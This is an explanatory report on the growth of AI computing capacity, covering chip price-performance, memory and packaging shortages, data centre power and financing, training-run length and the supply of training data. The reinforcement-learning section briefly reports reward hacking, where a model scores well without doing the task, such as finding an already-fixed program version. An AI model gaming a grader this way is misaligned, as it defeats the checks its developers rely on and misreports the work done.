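Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It calculates price-performance by dividing the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. A chip's performance is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't increase it.

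Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The table shows how their purchases changed, with shares calculated from Epoch AI's spending estimates. GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips, and the H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending, second quarter of 2024 | Share of spending, fourth quarter of 2025 |
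|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.32 | 10% | 0% |
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 70% | 1% |
| GB200 | 1.76 | 0% | 26% |
| GB300 | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | under 1% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 0% | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 (late 2025) | 19% | 15% |

While the H100 dominated sales, computing power per dollar rose mainly because the chip's estimated price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Google's and Amazon's chips appear cheaper for their performance partly because Epoch AI counts what those companies pay their manufacturers, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit.

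The 49% figure is a shaky basis for forecasts. It covers only twelve quarters, and most of the gain came from one change of chip generation. Epoch AI's longer series shows performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is 32% a year. Its earlier work on graphics chips found a doubling time of 2.07 years for chips typical of AI research and 2.95 years for the fastest chips. The quarterly data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the price rises of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes possible increases of up to 20% for packaging and 5% to 10% for advanced wafers in 2027, though TSMC has not confirmed the packaging increase.

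### From ASML to a finished chip

The supply chain for these chips depends on very few companies. ASML sells its machines to TSMC and the memory makers. In the third quarter of 2026, it sold 17 EUV systems for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. TSMC uses ASML's machines to print wafers of logic chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It has about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic, and Epoch AI puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM and ship it to TSMC, which packages it with the logic dies. A packaging mistake can ruin both the die and the memory. Export controls have largely cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei relies on a separate supply chain and accounted for roughly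 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and new factories take years to build. ASML planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and another 30% in 2028, but its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that this would not be enough. The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears AI spending boom is running out* (2026) reports that the first phase of a new site in Eindhoven will not be ready until 2029. Until then, ASML will upgrade machines already in use and sell faster versions.

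Growth of 30% a year amounts to 69% over two years. The computing power of AI chips sold would grow more than sixfold in that time at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. It can grow faster for a while because newer designs get more computing out of each wafer and AI companies can outbid other buyers for existing capacity. How long this can continue depends on how much of each component AI already uses.

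### From packaging to memory

The four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used almost all of the world's supply of some components in 2025 and a small share of others. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of these shares with its breakdown of what the four companies spent on components.

| Component | Share of 2025 supply used | Share of component spending, early 2024 | Share of component spending, late 2025 |
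|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | over 90% | 52% | 63% |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | 19% | 15% |
| Advanced logic | about 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | not estimated | 15% | 10% |

Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use advanced logic, so AI companies could get more of it by paying more than other customers. They couldn't do this with HBM and CoWoS, which manufacturers produce almost entirely for AI, so making more AI chips required more factories.

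According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then raised capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. Over the same period, HBM became scarce. New chips carried more of it, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all of the supply. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

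Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027. Packaging is also scarce. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023 and forecasts only slight relief by 2027. Estimates cited by Tom's Hardware put TSMC's packaging capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. But some packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, and Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation.

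Advanced logic is also becoming scarce. Most major AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3 nm node in 2026. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI will use just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The 12% figure is much lower because it covers an earlier year and also includes 5 nm, where phones and PCs used most of the capacity. If the 2027 forecast is right, AI companies could get at most 16% more wafers at this node by displacing all other customers. Further growth would require higher total output or better use of each wafer. SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years, partly because it was slow to invest. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

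### Fewer phones and PCs

The memory shortage has spread well beyond AI because the same companies make memory for phones and computers. Each gigabyte of HBM made for an AI chip uses wafer capacity that could have produced about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) summarises forecasts that the market research firm IDC published on 2 December. IDC says AI orders and multiyear contracts take up roughly half of the memory makers' available capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 to $586, and another 16.5% in 2027 to $682. It expects phone shipments to fall to 953 million in 2027, the first year below a billion since 2012, and PC shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to their lowest level since 2005.

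The cheapest phones account for much of the change. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. When cheap models disappear, the average price rises even if no remaining model costs more, so the increase in the average overstates the increase for any one phone. IDC expects total phone shipments to fall by 12.6% in 2027, while Counterpoint, a rival research firm, expects a 6% fall, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

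The expected end of the memory shortage keeps moving back. In December 2025, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) said it could persist well into 2027. IDC now expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and even then it thinks new capacity will go to AI and servers first, because they are more profitable for memory makers.

Weak phone sales free up logic wafers for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for smartphones to AI would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips. Those chips would also need HBM, so easing the wafer shortage this way would add to the HBM shortage.

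### Is Moore's law fading?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that Moore's law is getting harder to sustain. Chip density grew about 35% a year for four decades, but the research effort behind that growth was about 18 times higher in 2014 than in 1971. The paper measures effort in "effective researchers", which is the industry's research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. Each effective researcher contributed only about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a fall of nearly 7% a year.

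Density kept doubling throughout those decades because the chip market grew fast enough to pay for ever more research. Progress may continue, but density figures for recent nodes suggest that even much larger budgets no longer maintain the old pace. The study's measure of effort is rough, since chip companies' research budgets also pay for improvements unrelated to density.

The main reply is that transistor density matters less than it used to because packaging, memory and chip design now provide much of the improvement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are good evidence for this. By Epoch AI's measure, which excludes the benefit of lower-precision number formats, the Blackwell-based GB200 delivers 76% more performance per dollar than the H100 at its 2025 price. Smaller transistors can explain little of this gain, because Nvidia makes Blackwell on a variant of the same TSMC process as the H100.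 Better design and packaging probably explain most of it, but Nvidia's pricing may also have contributed. Epoch AI uses the price buyers pay, so if Nvidia accepted less profit per unit of performance, the result would look the same as a technical advance.

Smaller transistors yield more computing from the same wafer, but larger packages need more logic dies, memory and packaging capacity, which are already scarce. TSMC's planned package for 2029 would hold up to 24 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), three times as many as Blackwell.

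## How fast is computing capacity growing, and who pays?

AI chips add to computing capacity only once they are installed in a data centre that has electricity. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and estimates that the capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028.

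Growth was even faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

A little more than half of the current growth comes from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is growing about 70% a year. Multiplying this growth by the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar gives almost exactly the current 2.5-fold growth. The close match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and the price-performance trend ends in 2025.

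### What an AI data centre needs

An AI data centre needs land, a grid connection, enough power stations to supply it, cooling equipment and chips. Developers usually state its size in units of power, because the power supply determines how many chips it can run. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). Five sites of at least that size were due to come online in 2026.

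A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a higher figure, $44 billion per gigawatt, partly because it counts only the power used by the servers, not by cooling and other overheads. Of the $44 billion, $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else.

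These costs make a delay in powering a data centre more expensive than the electricity itself. Chips worth $30 billion lose value every year as better ones appear, even when idle. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centres in different countries and finds that "time to power is what matters most", ahead of energy prices and tax incentives.

AI hardware also puts unusual demands on a building. A server rack is a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. By 2027, a single rack could have the peak power demand of 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so the cooling system has to remove as much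 heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce.

Power demand is also very uneven. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to exchange results, so the load can swing by more than half the site's rated capacity within a second. Operators install batteries to smooth these swings. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030.

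### The wait for electricity

The grid connection usually takes longest. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that the wait for power in the United States rose from 12–18 months in 2022 to four years or more. Projects became much larger, and requests overwhelmed grid operators. In Northern Virginia, the wait grew from two years to as many as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

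The table combines these figures with lead times from Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* and *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the IEA's April 2026 findings.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| Large power transformer | 2 to 4 years, up to 5 for the largest |
| High-voltage line or substation | about twice as long as the data centre |
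| Gas turbine | 5 years |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| Expanding a regional grid | 10 to 15 years |

Epoch AI finds that companies can build gigawatt sites in about 2.1 years, but it counts from the start of construction, which leaves out any earlier years in a queue for power. Developers try to avoid these waits by looking for land that already has a large power connection or by generating their own electricity.

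Generating electricity on site may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA. US developers have proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site power, almost all of it from natural gas, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction in the spring of 2026. The IEA calculates that a site has to install 30% to 70% extra generating capacity to cover breakdowns, maintenance and changes in load. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, which lengthened the wait for turbines. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030.

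Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Their consumption grew 17% in a year, and that of AI-focused data centres grew 50%. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled over the same period. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, and chips sold late in the year were not yet running, which probably explains much of the gap between growth in computing power and growth in electricity use.

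In April, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its November outlook raises this to 1,000 TWh, about 3% of world demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The IEA also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Their combined capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts in September 2026 and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain. Not every plan will go ahead. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned data centres would need far more power than the grid now supplies at its peak.

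Some communities have tried to keep data centres out. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, has banned future data centres, and that residents oppose another OpenAI site in Michigan. A common complaint is that data centres raise electricity bills. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* quotes the IEA as finding no clear relationship so far between data centre growth and prices. A data centre that uses spare capacity and pays its share can lower other customers' bills, while one that requires a costly grid upgrade can raise them. Opposition can block a project even where the complaint is wrong. So far, though, the evidence consists of individual cases, and opposition has had no obvious effect on total capacity.

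### Who pays

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their expected 2026 capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion. That matches the IEA's figures for the largest technology companies, which spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to spend 75% more in 2026. Five companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

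Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of their operating cash flow. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake that cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They have borrowed to cover the difference. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that hyperscalers are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

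Hyperscalers have also promised to spend much more in future. The Bank of England estimates that their existing debts and the commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets total more than $4 trillion. Hyperscalers often support single-project companies by signing leases and purchase agreements or guaranteeing debts. According to World Journal, the Bank warned that such arrangements make it harder to judge whether the hyperscalers could pay everything they might come to owe.

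AI developers such as Anthropic mostly rent their computing, so someone else has to buy the chips first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for a group of Google's TPU chips that need more than a gigawatt of power:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years.
2. Investors promised to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for this one deal.
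3. That company buys the chips in stages, leases them to Anthropic and uses the rent to repay the investors.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

Most of the debt with Broadcom's guarantee pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. The guarantee accounts for at most this 2.75-percentage-point difference, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first, which itself lowers the rate they accept. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic, and Google similarly promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack, the company renting them on Anthropic's behalf, fails to pay.

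Broadcom and Google take on this risk because they earn more when Anthropic uses more TPUs. Google and Amazon both rent computing to Anthropic and own shares in it. Nvidia also backs other companies in its supply chain, and Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports fears of a "Bank of Nvidia". These arrangements make borrowing cheaper, but they also concentrate losses. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a large customer and also have to cover Anthropic's debts.

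### The investment loop

Revenue from today's models, along with the prospect of more, pays for the compute for the next ones. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks this cycle using run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026.

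Spending on compute has risen almost as fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that this spending quadruples each year at Anthropic and triples at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while its revenue run rate in August was just over $40 billion.

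Anthropic's finances have improved a great deal. In late 2025 it projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for the year, according to figures from The Information cited by Epoch AI. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was over $11.5 billion, as Lipschultz and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*. Its compute bill for the quarter was reportedly about $6 billion. TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that Anthropic made its first profit, while OpenAI's loss grew faster than its revenue. The revenue comparison somewhat favors Anthropic because, when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share.

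Expected revenue matters as much as current revenue. Anthropic announced its $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue run rate was under $9 billion, and lenders provided much of the money before its sales rose sharply. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives a total about eight times the company's run rate at the end of July. Commitments on that scale make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly for years.

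You and Bye see a possible slowdown. The two developers' combined revenue run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, then took about four months to double again, but the underlying reports are too imprecise to confirm that growth slowed. OpenAI also cut the prices of two models after business customers began moving work to cheaper Chinese ones. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, so either growth must slow before then or the economy must change radically.

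### Training is outgrowing the supply of chips

The compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the 2.5-fold growth in new capacity. If both trends continued, the total stock of chips would also settle into 2.5-fold growth, and the largest run's share of it would double every year:

5 / 2.5 = 2

Suppose the largest run now needs 2% of the work that all the world's AI chips can do in a year, and that this share doubles every year. It would reach 64% after five years and 100% after about 5.6 years.

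The actual starting share is probably lower. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 16,000 H100s a year at full speed. Chips rarely reach full speed in training, and at a third of full speed the run would need nearly 50,000. That is about 0.3% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025. Still, halving the starting share delays the limit by only one year. Starting from 0.3%, the largest run would need all the world's chips in a little over eight years.

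Developers will run short of chips well before then, because they also need them for experiments and for serving customers. The table shows Epoch AI's rough estimates of the computing capacity each leading developer could use at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
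| Meta Superintelligence Labs | uncertain, probably less than OpenAI |
| World total in operation | about 16 million |

The five together probably used less than half of the total. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but roughly half of its capacity went to its cloud business. Meta used many of its chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Smaller developers, open-weight models and AI systems for images, biology and robotics accounted for much of the rest.

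OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by outbidding other users. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

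Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies started with 20% of the world's AI compute, and each year their compute quadrupled while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry produces chips.

For computing capacity to keep growing fourfold a year beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI expects spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling that each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such spending would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

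Slower growth in compute is more likely, and it may start before the end of the decade. Progress would continue. If the largest training runs grew only as fast as computing capacity, their effective compute would still grow about 7.5-fold a year, half the current factor.

### How long can a training run last?

Developers can get more computation out of the same chips by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This growth cannot continue for long, because longer training runs have to start earlier, with older chips and methods.

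*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a critique of Epoch AI's argument, sets out the basic trade-off. A developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date T and has to choose a starting date S. A later start leaves less time for training, but each dollar of training achieves more by then. If this efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, the amount of useful training is proportional to:

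(T − S) × e^(g × S)

This is greatest when T − S, the length of the run, equals 1/g. With hardware improvements alone, g is 0.281 a year and the best length is about 43 months. Epoch AI's updated calculation also includes better algorithms, assuming that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. Then g is the sum of the natural logarithms of 1.35 and 3, about 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months.

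Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. This is a soft limit, since by the same formula a 12-month run would achieve only 6% less than an 8.6-month run, while an 18-month run would achieve 30% less. The formula assumes that hardware and algorithms improve smoothly, but new chips arrive in large steps.

While training runs are still getting longer, developers can increase training compute fivefold each year with only about 3.6 times as much computing power running at once. When runs stop getting longer, that computing power will also have to grow fivefold a year, just as spare capacity is becoming harder to find. Developers could connect several data centres for a single run, but this would not increase the total number of chips.

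### Is the boom a bubble?

The Bank of England gave the most prominent recent warning on 26 November 2026. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices still looked stretched on some measures. Investors were already nervous. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, though prices later partly recovered. A fund that invests in specialised AI cloud companies had fallen more than 43% since the start of the year.

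In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England said that current share prices depend on successful construction of infrastructure, continued access to finance and the pace at which the wider economy adopts AI. These conditions affect one another. If businesses adopted AI more slowly than expected, developers would earn less and lenders would become more cautious, which would delay construction. Guarantees from suppliers would spread the losses further.

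However, there is strong evidence that demand exceeds supply. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, even though new chips were arriving at a record rate. Axios reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, despite record spending. The cost of a given amount of computing was falling, but usage was rising faster.

This shortage makes it unlikely that many AI chips will sit idle soon, but it is weaker evidence that they will earn back their cost, because part of the demand comes from developers spending their investors' money. Revenue from customers is a better test. If the roughly $700 billion that hyperscalers were expected to invest in 2026 paid for assets that lasted five years, those assets would have to bring in about $140 billion a year to recover their cost. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry's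 revenue was running at about $175 billion a year in June. That revenue also has to cover staff, electricity and equipment from other years. However, hyperscalers also use part of their equipment for other cloud services and advertising, which bring in additional revenue.

Current AI revenue is too small to justify the spending, but another year or two of growth at recent rates could be enough. Investors could be right about demand for AI and still lose money on particular companies, especially those with large debts and few customers.

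Lenders have not pulled back so far. The week before the Bank's warning, SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt to fund access to chips. But the Bank reported that some private credit funds were becoming more selective about data centre deals, and that AI borrowing might push up real interest rates worldwide. In July it had found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers.

A financial crash would mainly reduce purchases of new chips. Existing data centres would remain, and their owners would probably rent them out at lower prices. If budgets merely stopped growing and performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate, the capacity sold each quarter would still grow by about 49% a year, compared with 150% now.

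## Will AI developers run out of data?

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips. By the Chinchilla rule, a developer who uses a hundred times more compute should train on ten times more text.

Today's training data exists because people moved their reading, writing and work onto computers. A model can learn to predict the text of a web page without anyone labelling the page first. Some data also records people's judgements of quality. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 mostly on pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Captions match pictures with words, and software projects record bugs, the changes that fixed them and the tests that the repaired program passes.

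Most of the data that computers store is of little use for training a language model. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) cite a 2018 estimate that the world creates, captures or copies 33 billion terabytes of data a year. Their figures put the text on all the pages in Google's index at about 2,000 terabytes, or one part in 16 million. The larger figure includes copies and every kind of file, so it could double without anyone writing new text. The amount of text on the web probably grows by 0% to 10% a year.

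### How much human text is there?

Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index of about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that makes roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion. The table shows this estimate next to their others, with images and video converted into equivalent text tokens.

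| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | |
| Video | 1,350 | |

They then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Experiments with filters suggested that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. But models can train on the same text several times before the benefit fades, so they multiplied the stock by up to five. For example, keeping a fifth of the indexed web and counting it three times gives 306 trillion tokens. Their own estimate is about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

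The largest known datasets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The researchers combined this trend with a forecast of training compute and expected a single training run to use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. In an earlier version of the study, they had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. That prediction was wrong mainly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and because training on the same text repeatedly did less harm than expected.

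The first year of that interval is nearly over, but leading developers don't publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can only roughly check the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a training run that balances model size and text as Chinchilla did would use up the stock at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times as much compute as Grok 4 used in 2025. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach that level in about mid-2028, close to the original forecast.

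However, developers often train a smaller model on more text than they would under the Chinchilla rule, because small models are cheaper to run. With Grok 4's compute, training at the Chinchilla ratio would take about 41 trillion tokens. Training at ten times that ratio, as Meta did with its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, would take 130 trillion, and at a hundred times, 410 trillion. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates that frontier models use up to a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. These token counts are overestimates for a run that uses part of its compute for reinforcement learning, but some developers may already have used most of the good public text.

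After that point, a developer could still make progress by training a larger model on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues think this could deliver the equivalent of another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. Hiring people to write more is unrealistic. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

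### Text written by models

Models can write much faster than people. OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. A new model learns from this text as it does from human text, but the developer can choose the subject and form. For example, a model might rewrite a muddled web page as a clear explanation, or write a thousand variations on an algebra problem. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web pages without changing their meaning, because the usual filters discard much of what developers collect.

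The main danger of training on model output is model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare things tend to drop out when each model learns only from a sample of the previous model's output. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, and a successor trained only on those documents could not recover it. The chance that the fact has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors learn.

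Researchers disagree about how much generated text is safe to train on. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* summarises findings that even a very small share can cause collapse, including in larger models. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing in human text reduced the damage. Developers can keep their human text and discard poor output, so they are unlikely to face the worst case, in which each model learns only from the previous model's output.

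Filtering generated text is a more practical problem, because a program can reject a wrong calculation far more reliably than a dull or subtly false essay. Rewriting a page also adds no facts beyond those in the original or in the model that rewrites it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought generated data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. Developers now use it widely, but little public evidence shows how far it can extend a frontier-sized dataset.

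### Practice with a grader

A model can learn from its own attempts when a computer can check the answer. It tries the same problem many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing because the scores don't differ.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use such exercises. Several wanted problems that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a problem once the success rate reaches about 70%. A collection of problems therefore becomes less useful as models improve, and developers have to keep finding harder ones.

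A model also needs software in which to practise office work. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. A data company builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a marking scheme. The model then makes slide decks over and over, and training reinforces whatever scores well. Companies sell similar copies of shopping sites, spreadsheets and financial terminals.

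These simulated workplaces, called reinforcement learning environments, are expensive. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. Training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money in compute than the task itself cost.

The most common worry in the interviews was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might find a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Even without reward hacking, a solution can pass every test and still be badly designed. One founder said the hard part of using human experts is managing them and checking their work, not finding them, and some contractors may secretly use AI to do the work.

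Faulty tasks are common even in prominent collections. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and that 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined had substantial problems. SWE-bench Verified tests finished models, but its tasks have the same parts as training tasks: a program, an instruction and an automatic grader. Huxiu also reports that developers have blacklisted some suppliers over messy data.

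### Private data and records of use

Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of the non-public text would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half. It would also be a grave breach of users' privacy. The text is scattered among competing companies and is probably of lower quality than ordinary web pages. Developers may also have to pay to license copyrighted works or leave them out.

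Developers get more value from small amounts of specialised material. Data companies buy firms' private code, including bugs and the engineers' fixes, and pay lawyers, doctors and scientists to write questions and judge answers. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* that Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, the large general models behind AI products. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. Sharing private material with suppliers also carries a security risk, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor after an attack in March.

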